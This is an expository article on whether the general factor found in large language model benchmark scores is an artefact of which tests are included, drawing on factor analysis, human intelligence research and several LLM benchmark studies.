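# Whether the general factor in AI benchmark scores comes from the choice of tests

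## How factor analysis works and why the choice of tests matters

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and follow instructions in ordinary language. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. Several hundred benchmarks now exist, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. A single underlying dimension, which researchers call a general factor, can therefore account for most of the differences between models. The term comes from the study of human intelligence, where the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on quite different ones.

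How much a general factor means depends on the tests. Most benchmarks consist of written questions or computer tasks, most are short, and few set the model against an opponent. They seldom test whether a model can persuade someone, notice a lie, handle objects or run a campaign over months. If the general factor extends to those skills, a modest set of benchmarks can roughly predict how good a system will be at nearly anything. If it does not, the same set measures one family of skills well and provides little information about the rest. Both possibilities are compatible with a very strong general factor in existing benchmarks.

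### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. For example, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from the public leaderboard of the firm Artificial Analysis and kept the 96 model configurations (each one model at one setting of reasoning effort) that had a score on all twelve benchmarks. These twelve benchmarks are the battery, the set of tests in one analysis. Each row represents a test-taker, which in other studies can be a person or a group of people.

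Benchmarks use different units, so the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Every column then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average, over all models, of the product of their standardised scores. It runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a model's score on one benchmark does not help predict its score on the other with a straight line. The square of the correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line prediction captures, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 49% and one of 0.2 to 4%.

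When every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, the battery has a positive manifold. Zhu found one, with all 66 pairs positively correlated and an average rank correlation of 0.79. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found another in eight older benchmarks, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.96, though Krakauer required only five models in common for each pair.

In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the standardised columns that varies most across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, and there are as many components as tests. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. Each standardised test has a variance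 of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. Dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the variance explained, which is the share of the total variance in scores that the component accounts for. In Zhu's analysis of twelve tests, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, so the first component explained 79% of the variance.

A test's loading is its correlation with the component, which equals the test's weight times the square root of the component's eigenvalue. Authors sometimes report weights as loadings. Krakauer's loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for a battery of five benchmarks, for example, are weights, and the corresponding correlations are about 0.93 to 0.98.

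Factor analysis starts instead from an assumption about where the scores come from. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of scores, f is its position on one or more unobserved dimensions (the factors), L is the table of loadings, and e is whatever is specific to each test. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so the analyst picks the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. The term e includes mistakes in the answer key and odd wording in the instructions, as well as any real skill that only one test in the battery requires.

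Kearns points out that principal component analysis, read as a model, is the same equation with e set to zero. A component summarises the total variance, including noise, whereas a factor represents only the variance that tests share, called common variance. Under either method, a general factor is one on which every test in the battery loads positively. The difference between total and common variance affects how to read the percentages. Zhu's 79% is a share of total variance, but Zhu's 74.5% for the first factor is a share of the common variance in a three-factor solution. With one factor, the share of common variance would be 100% by construction.

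Some researchers use an item response model, which predicts a score from the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty. In the version Kearns describes, the chance of a right answer is c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the ability, b is the difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. Researchers who use a single θ for each test-taker assume from the start that ability has one dimension. The research organisation Epoch AI makes this assumption in its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single capability score fitted to several dozen benchmarks.

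### How many dimensions to keep

Any table yields as many components as it has tests, and most of them are worthless. *Risky Business*, a methodological paper on survey data, calls the choice of how many to keep the most important decision in the analysis. The oldest popular rule is to keep components with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should account for more variance than a single test. But even in a table of random numbers, the largest eigenvalues are above 1, because some columns in a finite table correlate by chance.

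Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a dimension of the real table only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the random eigenvalues in the same position. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. Only one dimension is kept under either rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and ten benchmarks from the same leaderboard. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all loadings were above 0.76.

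However, a large first component does not determine how many factors there are. In the data behind *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components are above the noise line. This depends partly on sample size. The noise line falls towards 1 as rows are added, so a large table can reveal a dimension that does not show up in a small one.

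The rows should also be independent test-takers, but often they aren't. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Cartography* that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, are lightly altered copies of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are. Kearns doubts that there is a stable population of models to sample from, since companies may release only the ones that did well in internal tests.

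### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that text tests correlate 0.7 with one another, that social tests (of persuasion or spotting lies, say) also correlate 0.7 with one another, and that any text test correlates 0.2 with any social test. We would expect this pattern if the tests measured two fairly distinct abilities. Kearns similarly argues that if mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz, there is no reason to speak of a mathematical ability in particular.

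If nine text tests all correlate at 0.7 with one another, the first principal component gives each the same weight, 1/3. Its variance is 1 plus eight correlations of 0.7, or 6.6, which is 73% of the total variance of 9. The other eight eigenvalues are 0.3 each. Factor analysis gives a similar result, with a single factor that accounts for 70% of the variance and on which every test loads 0.84 (roughly the square root of 0.7). The component's share is three points higher because it includes some test-specific variance.

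The next example adds one social test. The text component has a variance of 6.6, the social test has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 9 × 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The two largest eigenvalues are the solutions of λ² − 7.6λ + 6.24 = 0, which are 6.66 and 0.94. So the first component explains 67% of the variance, and the second falls below the cut-off under both rules. A paper on this battery would report one general factor with a positive loading for every test. The only sign of a problem would be the social test's low loading, 0.27 compared with 0.86 for each text test. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor explains 7% of the social test's variance and 73% of each text test's.

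The social ability is even harder to see in the factor model. A single factor with loadings of 0.84 for the text tests and 0.24 for the social test reproduces every correlation in the table exactly, since 0.84 × 0.24 is 0.2. That factor explains only 6% of the social test's variance. The other 94% goes into e, which combines the social ability with noise.

With five tests of each kind, each group on its own has a leading eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. The correlations of 0.2 between the groups add 1.0 to this for the average of all ten tests and subtract 1.0 for the contrast between text and social tests. The resulting eigenvalues of 4.8 and 2.8 account for 48% and 28% of the variance, and both are large enough to keep. The factor model now has two factors, one for each kind of test, with a correlation of 0.29 between them.

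| Battery | Variance explained by first component | Second eigenvalue | Loading of a text test on first component | Loading of a social test on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 text | 73% | 0.30 | 0.86 | – |
| 9 text, 1 social | 67% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 9 text, 3 social | 57% | 2.16 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 5 text, 5 social | 48% | 2.80 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The models' abilities are the same in every row of this table, and only the battery differs. The last battery still has a general factor by the usual definition, because all ten tests load positively on the first component, but that factor no longer looks like the only thing worth measuring.

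Adding a single test is enough to find out whether the general factor extends to a skill. If the social test had correlated 0.7 with the text tests, it would have loaded 0.85, the same as they would, and the first component would still have explained 73% of the variance. A loading that high is unlikely to occur by accident, but a low loading is harder to interpret because a noisy, badly made test loads weakly on every factor.

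Establishing a separate factor requires several tests of the skill that can correlate with one another. Adding two social tests to the nine text tests would raise the second eigenvalue to 1.56, roughly the level of Zhu's noise line for a table of similar size. Adding three would raise it to 2.16, well above that line. The added tests also need to differ in form, because five versions of one quiz would produce a factor too, and it might reflect only the quiz's format.

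### Three claims that go under one name

People who speak of a general factor in AI may mean that the benchmarks in the analysis correlate with each other, that untested skills would also correlate with those benchmarks, or that a single cause explains the correlations. People often treat evidence for the first, more modest claim as evidence for the other two.

There is little doubt that the usual benchmarks correlate, since positive manifolds turn up regularly in different samples of models. The claim that a single cause explains them is much less certain. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a capacity that would explain it, and lists several theories of human intelligence that accept the regularity but reject the capacity. In one, which dates to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, each test draws on many small, independent skills. If those skills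 have equal weight and any two text tests have 70% of them in common, the tests will correlate at 0.7 even though no general capacity exists. Another theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop.

Some possible explanations for correlated benchmark scores are specific to language models. Krakauer mentions that developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores rise together without any shared mechanism. A wide spread of model sizes and release dates also raises correlations, because small old models do badly at everything and large new ones do well. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

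A good statistical fit doesn't identify the cause either. Hardy and colleagues fitted six structures to answers from more than 4,000 models. In one, a general factor acts on a separate ability for each benchmark. Another has a general factor alongside unrelated benchmark-specific factors. A third has no general factor, only six abilities that correlate. All three scored 0.05 on a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better. The third structure did much worse at predicting answers left out of the fitting, which counts against it. But a structure with six unrelated abilities, which had the worst misfit at 0.09, predicted those answers about as well as any.

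### Coverage bias

The claim about untested skills depends most directly on the choice of tests. In the example, someone who concluded from the nine text tests that one dimension covers abilities in general would be wrong, even though every calculation was right. This is coverage bias, an error in a conclusion about abilities in general that arises because the battery leaves out or barely samples some abilities. Adding more models or using a better rule for counting factors does not correct it.

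A sound factor analysis needs tests that many models have already taken, which makes the problem worse. Zhu required at least sixty scores per benchmark and so dropped APEX-Agents, a benchmark of agentic tasks (tasks in which a model takes many actions with tools instead of giving one answer), because only 26 configurations had taken it. Zhu also left the one benchmark with images out of the main analysis, because requiring a score on it would have cut the table from 96 rows to 66 at most. These decisions are reasonable, but together they tend to exclude new or expensive kinds of test from the analyses that could show whether the general factor extends to them.

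In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) sorted 452 publicly reported benchmarks into the 41 general work activities in the US government's catalogue of occupations. Processing information and making decisions had the most benchmarks, while physical and managerial activities had none. Hudson took the list from a website that collects results for language models, so tests for robots would probably be missing even if many exist.

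Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 benchmarks, all of them agentic, with 72,342 tasks. The tasks cluster in computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers, while management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%. Two of the 43 benchmarks are social and two are physical. Together, the tasks cover 85.4% of the skill categories in the catalogue, but one task is enough for a category to count as covered, and a digital task can count towards a skill that people mostly exercise with their hands. As the example shows, a skill measured by only one test in a battery can have almost no effect on the result.

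Leaving a skill out of a test battery does not bias the general factor if that skill would have correlated 0.7 with everything else, and there is some evidence that the factor extends to skills outside the battery. Zhu held out, one at a time, four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work and multi-step work with tools, and tried to predict each from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores. The eleven included the other three work benchmarks, however, and Zhu did not run the harder test of withholding all four together. Even so, the average predicted performance well on tasks such as banking workflows, which are quite different from science questions. All of these tasks are still work at a computer, and Zhu adds that a new benchmark for an ability the battery does not yet represent has to be checked against some standard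 outside the battery.

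## Whether different batteries of human intelligence tests give the same factor

Psychologists have argued about coverage bias in human intelligence tests for about a century. Spearman thought that the choice of tests hardly matters, a principle he called the "indifference of the indicator" in 1927. He reasoned that every mental task draws on the general factor (*g*) to some degree, so any large and varied collection of tasks will measure it. Jensen (1986) likewise expected very different batteries to agree "provided the tests are fairly numerous and varied".

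The argument relies on averaging. Suppose each test correlates 0.7 with *g* and everything else affecting its score is specific to that test. The sum of k such tests then correlates with *g* at the square root of 0.49k / (1 + 0.49(k − 1)), which is 0.7 for one test and 0.95 for ten. These specific influences average out, so it doesn't matter which ten tests the psychologist picked. But if all ten share something else, such as a format, adding more tests that share it won't average it out.

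Louis Leon Thurstone, an American psychologist who argued for several separate abilities, objected that a general factor is just the average of the abilities a battery calls for, so a different battery would give a different average. Raymond Cattell and John Horn later rejected general intelligence mainly for this reason, according to Johnson and Bouchard (2005). John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 data sets, accepted a general factor but thought its character depended somewhat on the tests in the battery.

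### Several batteries, one group of people

In an early check in 1987, Thorndike inserted 17 tests, one at a time, into six batteries of eight tests that the US Army Air Forces had used to classify aircrew. A test that loaded highly on the general factor in one battery tended to do so in the others. The loadings correlated between 0.52 and 0.94 across batteries, with a median of 0.83. Other researchers kept the same tests but changed the statistical method, and found correlations above 0.9 between the resulting scores. This is much weaker evidence that different batteries give the same factor, because Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that the correlation between two weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests approaches 1 as the number of tests grows, if all the weights are positive.

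Neither approach compares the general factors of different batteries directly. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) did so in *Just one g*, using data from 436 adults in a Minnesota study of twins reared apart, their spouses and other relatives. They took 42 tests from three batteries. The 14 tests from the Comprehensive Ability Battery emphasized inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, while the 17 from the Hawaii Battery emphasized non-verbal reasoning and patterns. The 11 from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale were more balanced and mostly required free answers. Different teams built the batteries, and no task appeared in more than one, although each had a vocabulary test.

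The researchers first grouped the tests within each battery into narrower factors, such as memory or verbal ability, and placed a general factor above them. They then joined the three models and estimated the correlations between the three general factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. When they replaced the three with a single *g*, their measure of misfit rose only from 2,072.7 to 2,078.5. This increase of 5.8 is below the 7.8 needed for significance with a change of three parameters, so the model with one general factor did not fit significantly worse than the model with three.

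These are correlations between inferred factors, after the model has removed whatever is specific to each test. Correlations between actual scores are lower. Suppose we added a second battery of nine similar tests to the earlier example of nine text tests that all correlate 0.7 with each other. The factors of the two batteries would correlate 1.0, but their first components would correlate 0.95.

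The Minnesota result also allows for substantial abilities other than *g*. Test loadings on *g* ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree. Johnson and colleagues estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise because some of it correlated between batteries.

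Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. This was a harder test in some ways, because the seamen were similar in age and had a somewhat restricted range of ability, and the batteries contained few verbal tests but many tests of perception and dexterity. The correlations between general factors were all at least 0.95, except those with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77.

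The Cattell test consists of four sets of matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of figures. Someone with a knack for such puzzles does better on all four, so the analysis cannot separate that knack from *g*. In a varied battery, it would affect only one test and be counted in that test's specific variance. The Cattell factor correlates 0.77 with the general factor of the other battery, so the two share 59% of their variance. In the Minnesota data, the best-known set of matrix puzzles, Raven's Progressive Matrices, loaded only 0.67 on *g*, less than any of the three vocabulary tests, even though matrix puzzles are reputed to be the purest measure of *g*.

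The Cattell test is small as well as narrow, so size might explain the disagreement. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, drew small batteries at random from the Minnesota tests, added one test at a time, and correlated the first component of each battery with *g* from a hierarchical model of the full set. The average correlation was 0.81 for batteries of two tests, 0.89 for four and 0.93 for eight. Noise in the scores lowers these correlations, but the overlap between the small batteries and the full set raises them. The comparison is therefore rough, but if four random tests can reach 0.89, small size alone probably doesn't explain a correlation of 0.77 between factors with the noise already removed.

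Small batteries also made the loadings of individual tests unstable. Block Design, in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks, loaded from 0.47 to 0.93 depending on which pair of tests Major added it to. A test of numerical ability loaded higher in a battery that already had two tests with numbers. Major, Johnson and Bouchard (2011) subtitled a journal article on the subject *Why small, single-factor models do not adequately represent g*.

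Agreement also falls when the batteries test different kinds of skills. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared a general factor from cognitive tests with one from tests of reading, writing and mathematics, in samples of 2,520 and 4,969 children and adolescents. The average correlation between the two factors was about 0.83, which is strong but well below 1. Spearman was therefore mostly right about broad batteries of the usual mental tests, but Thurstone's objection still applies to narrow or small batteries.

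### Why agreement does not establish a single cause

Johnson and colleagues read their result as evidence of a common underlying component of general intelligence, but theories without such a component predict the same result.

Suppose that two tests from the same battery correlate at r on average, and two tests from different batteries at s. If the correlations are uniform, the general factors of the two batteries correlate at s/r. In the invented example, the text and social factors therefore correlated at 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. The factors of two batteries of text tests would correlate at 0.7/0.7, or 1. The factors agree perfectly whenever tests correlate as strongly across batteries as within them.

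Thomson proposed that tests draw on a pool of small skills. If two batteries sample widely from the same pool, a test shares as many skills with the tests in the other battery as with those in its own. Tests then correlate as strongly across batteries as within them, so the two batteries' factors correlate perfectly, even though no skill in the pool is general.

Two test batteries can give the same general factor even when no general cause exists. This happens in mutualism, a model that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, in which abilities help each other develop. A larger vocabulary, for example, makes it easier to learn from books, and what a child learns there helps with reasoning. Each ability has its own limit K, set by genes and environment, and settles at x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j, where M_ij is the boost that ability i gets from each unit of ability j. If there are ten abilities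 with independent, equally variable limits, and every M is 0.08, any two abilities correlate 0.58 and the first component explains 62% of the variance. If the ten are then split into two batteries of five, the two general factors correlate 1.0.

Process overlap theory, proposed by Kovacs and Conway in 2016, gives more weight to a limited set of executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Each test needs some of these along with skills specific to its subject. The executive processes act as a bottleneck on many tests because strength in a specific skill cannot make up for their failure. In this theory, tests correlate because they use overlapping processes, and *g* is a summary of that overlap. *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, by Hampshire, Highfield and colleagues, makes a similar argument from brain imaging. They matched components of intelligence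 to distinct brain networks and simulated a general factor from tasks that use several networks at once.

These theories make different predictions about skills that no battery has tested. If *g* is a property of the whole brain, it should show up in nearly any mental skill. On Thomson's theory, a new skill correlates with the old tests only to the extent that it draws on the same pool. Process overlap theory predicts a weak correlation for any skill that relies little on executive processes. Comparing batteries of familiar tests can't show which prediction is right.

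### Skills that human batteries also neglect

The batteries in the Minnesota study came from different teams, but the teams had similar ideas about what a mental test is, and the researchers narrowed the selection further. To save time and avoid duplication, they did not give the Hawaii Battery's test of social perception or the Comprehensive Ability Battery's test of aiming. They also removed a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. Leaving these tests out is defensible in a study of cognitive ability, but it means that a correlation of 0.99 between the batteries provides no information about the skills they measure. Floyd (2013) notes that errors from the choice of tests are most evident when a battery over-represents some abilities and under-represents others.

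For emotional skills, the best evidence favours a broad *g*. MacCann and colleagues (2014) gave 688 college students tests of five conventional abilities and of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Emotional intelligence formed a factor alongside the conventional ones and loaded 0.80 on *g*, so *g* accounted for 64% of its variance. This counts against the idea that anything social must be separate from ordinary intelligence. But the students judged faces and pictures and answered questions about described situations. Such tests mainly measure knowledge, and someone who knows the best way to calm an angry colleague may still be bad at doing it.

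The Dutch batteries included many tests of manual dexterity, and their general factors still agreed. That agreement could occur whether dexterity is closely related to *g* or almost unrelated to it. If it is almost unrelated, the other tests would determine the general factor in every battery, and the factors would still match. The dexterity tests' own loadings on the general factor would distinguish the two cases.

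Lie detection is a different problem because people hardly differ in it. Bond and DePaulo (2008) combined 247 samples in which people judged, without special aids, whether strangers were lying. After they removed the differences that chance would produce, the standard deviation in true ability was less than one percentage point. The best judges' scores were no higher than luck would produce in groups of that size. People differed more in how inclined they were to believe others.

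If people barely differ in a skill, a short test of it cannot correlate much with anything. On a lie-detection test with 20 statements and accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If true ability has a standard deviation of one point, it accounts for less than 1% of the variance in scores, and the test could correlate at most about 0.09 with any other measure. So a low loading for lie detection in a human battery would not show that it is a separate ability. We also couldn't use that loading to predict the result for AI models, which may differ from one another far more than people do.

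### The several-batteries design

The design of the Johnson studies could test the general factor in AI benchmarks more directly than adding more benchmarks of the usual kind. At least two teams build batteries independently, and every test-taker takes all of them. The analyst fits a hierarchical model to each battery, estimates the correlation between the general factors, and checks whether a model with a single *g* fits significantly worse.

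The design can reveal coverage bias only if at least one battery consists largely of tests of neglected skills. If two teams both wrote science questions and coding problems, they would probably find near-perfect agreement, whatever the models' social or physical abilities. Adding one persuasion test to each of two otherwise ordinary batteries would not be enough, because the ordinary tests would dominate both general factors, as they may have outweighed dexterity in the Dutch study.

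The Cattell test's correlation fell to 0.77 even though it measures something as conventional as matrix puzzles, so a low correlation between AI test batteries would need a control. Suppose that a battery of persuasion tests correlated 0.77 with the usual benchmarks. Persuasion might be partly separate from general ability, or the battery might just be narrow. Giving the same models an equally narrow battery, such as one of geometry problems, would help to separate the two explanations. If geometry also correlated at about 0.77, there would be little reason to think that persuasion in particular is separate from general ability.

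## Three factors or one in HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard

In the Minnesota study, the same people took all three batteries. The researchers who first applied factor analysis to language models had no such data and relied on scores that public leaderboards had already collected. Two early studies used different leaderboards and reached seemingly opposed conclusions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on tasks from HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford University, and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found a general factor with a mean loading of 0.81 that accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

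### What each battery contained

HELM had 34 tasks, and Burnell and colleagues kept 27, mainly by dropping tasks with missing scores or no clear cognitive basis. Many of the 27 involve reading a text, such as answering questions about a passage, summarising a news article or deciding whether an online comment is toxic. Others involve mathematics, legal reasoning, factual recall or completing abstract patterns. Four measure language modelling, the skill that developers train first. Three of these test how well a model predicts the next word in samples of English, and the fourth tests whether it gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The models dated from 2020 to January 2023 and had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Eight of them had instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests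 instead of just continuing a text.

The 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac list come from only four benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. In WinoGrande, it fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. The other nine tests are parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. One combines international law, business ethics and philosophy, and three draw on the same section of elementary mathematics. None of the 12 tests involves summarising or next-word prediction.

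The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in HELM and 0.73 in the leaderboard battery. Differences in statistical method, tests or models could explain why the studies disagreed.

### How much the method explains

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, re-expressing the solution so that each task loads mainly on one factor, and allowed the factors to correlate. Whatever all the tasks share then shows up only as correlations between the factors, which were 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac instead specified a general factor in advance and let every test load on it.

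Finding three correlated factors, as Burnell did, doesn't rule out a general factor above them. A general factor would reproduce the correlations between Burnell's three if it loaded about 1.0 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling. This isn't evidence that a general factor exists, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

We can also compare the two batteries by how much of the total variance the first principal component explains. If k tests correlate at r on average, a component that weights them all equally explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance, and the first principal component explains at least that much. This gives at least 58% for the HELM tasks and at least 75% for the leaderboard tests. HELM therefore has a large general dimension too, although a few pairs of its tasks correlate negatively. The lowest correlation,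 −0.25, is between judging film reviews and answering questions from the American law school admission test.

Ilić and Gignac also found that one factor was not enough. Parallel analysis supported keeping one dimension, but a single-factor model fitted badly, at 0.814 on an index where they required 0.95. A two-factor model reached only 0.870. Their final model, which reached 0.977, has a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading with a mean loading of 0.50, and extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model of HELM fitted much worse. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit for which 0.10 or less usually counts as acceptable, was 0.26, compared with 0.089 for Ilić and Gignac's final model. Burnell and colleagues attribute the poor fit to their small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that handles small samples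 better, and the results also favoured three factors.

In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) applied the same procedure to the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM Lite, a lighter edition of HELM. The second factor explained 19% of the variance in HELM Lite but only 3% in the Open LLM Leaderboard. Because the method was the same, this difference must come from the tests or the models.

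### How much the tests and the models explain

Three benchmarks, HellaSwag, GSM8K and MMLU, appear in both of the original studies. The correlations between them average 0.66 among Burnell's models and 0.72 among Ilić and Gignac's, whichever of the three knowledge tests is used for MMLU. The studies' average correlations differ by 0.17 for the full batteries but by only 0.06 for the shared benchmarks, so most of the gap seems to come from the tests they don't share. This check is rough because it uses only three correlations per study, and each of Burnell's is uncertain because it is based on only 29 models.

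The four language-modelling tasks account for part of the gap. In Burnell's table, their average correlation is 0.85 with one another and 0.38 with the other 23 tasks. Without them, HELM's average correlation would be about 0.62.

Nine of the twelve tests in Ilić and Gignac's battery come from MMLU, and some of those nine are nearly duplicates, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. The duplicates give MMLU a large influence on what the general factor measures, but they don't explain why the correlations are high. When a single knowledge test represents MMLU, the four benchmarks still correlate 0.78 on average, slightly more than the original twelve tests.

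The choice of models matters most for Burnell's separate factors. On the reasoning factor, two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58. The next best model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. These two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. On the language-modelling factor, one small instruction-tuned model, which scored −4.00, accounts for 56% of the variance. A Bayesian method can't correct for this because it uses the same 29 models. The reasoning factor may be real, but most of the evidence for it is that two models did much better than the rest on a group of tasks.

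The effect of the choice of tests also depends on which models are sampled. Instruction tuning correlated 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. The negative correlation makes sense because instruction tuning trains a model to do something other than continue a text. Detecting it requires next-word tests and a sample with both tuned and untuned models. If either were missing, the language-modelling factor would probably be much weaker.

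Ilić and Gignac's sample is more robust to near-copies. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies in three ways, which left samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591. The results were similar in all three. However, all the models came from one leaderboard, so this check provides little evidence about other kinds of models.

Burnell and colleagues accept that their factors depend on which tasks are included. They mention creative writing as an ability that HELM might have missed, and they suggest that its 27 tasks, though they seem varied, measure only three main abilities.

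### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac's general factor is stronger than the one in human intelligence tests, where the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance. They offer two explanations. The first is that tests for language models can be very long, with a median of 300 questions in their battery, and long tests contain less noise. But their six shortest tests still correlated 0.63 on average. The second is that their battery was narrower than a good human one, with no spatial tests, which they accept may have inflated the general factor. Narrowness is probably not the whole explanation either, since the Wechsler verbal tests are also alike but correlate only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

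They call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. They take intelligence to involve solving new problems, whereas a model may have been trained on many similar ones. They cite a 2011 proposal by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, made after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, that experts in human intelligence write a unique set of tests for a computer to take without preparation. The leaderboard tests cannot serve this purpose because they are all public.

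A factor analysis can't settle the question, because broad training would make test scores correlate just as a general ability would. The two explanations have different implications for untested skills. If the factor reflects achievement, it should extend to skills that the training text covers well and be less reliable for those it covers poorly. Text about arithmetic is plentiful, for example, but few texts describe how it feels to turn a stiff key.

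### Reasoning and programming as smaller components

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also settled on three dimensions, but not the same three. They used eight benchmarks and 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. Five of the benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and the school science questions in ARC-C) resemble the tests in the earlier studies. The others cover truthfulness, several languages and programming.

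The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, so the paper calls it general capability. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, which the paper interprets as reasoning, and the third mostly reflected programming. Together the three explained about 97%. These findings are compatible with both earlier results, since they include a dominant general dimension and smaller ones that people could reasonably name.

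Burnell's battery had no programming benchmark and Ruan's had no next-word tests, and neither analysis produced a factor or component for the skill its battery left out. The sample of models also mattered, because Ruan and colleagues included some trained specifically on code. Without those models, programming scores might have followed the general component more closely. Ruan and colleagues warn that such analyses depend heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

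They mainly wanted to predict results on harder tasks. They described each model by its scores S on the components and estimated its performance on a new task as σ(β·S + α). Here β gives the weight of each component for that task, α sets the overall level, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. They fitted the formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how GPT-4, a much stronger OpenAI model, would do on two collections of agentic tasks.

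This is good evidence that scores on ordinary benchmarks help predict performance on tasks outside the battery, including tasks with many steps. But programming ability mattered most for the agentic tasks, and only one benchmark in the battery measured it. Without that benchmark, the predictions would probably have been worse, even though the first component would still have explained most of the variance.

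### What a change of language can show

Holm and colleagues built eight tests in Danish, including questions from the Danish citizenship test, a translated part of HellaSwag, reading comprehension, news summaries, replies to questions on Twitter, and finding names in a text. Across 83 models, one principal component explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported a single factor. The paper also gives 93% and 95% for that factor, but these look like shares of common variance, because the 93% and the second factor's 7% add up to 100%. The 75% is therefore the better figure to compare with the other studies.

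The Danish result makes it unlikely that the general factor comes from peculiarities of English wording or from models memorising English benchmark questions. Most of the data, including the 605 citizenship questions, had not been used for this kind of testing before, although the underlying texts were public and could have been in the training data.

However, the format stays largely the same when the language changes. Five of the eight tests are multiple-choice, and all eight consist of short texts with a single reply. If the English tests correlate partly because they all require a model to follow written instructions and answer in the right form, the Danish ones will correlate for the same reason. Danish itself is another common cause, because a model trained on little Danish will do badly on all eight tests, whatever its other strengths. This alone could produce a general factor. Holm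 and colleagues accordingly describe their factor as consistency in adapting to a language.

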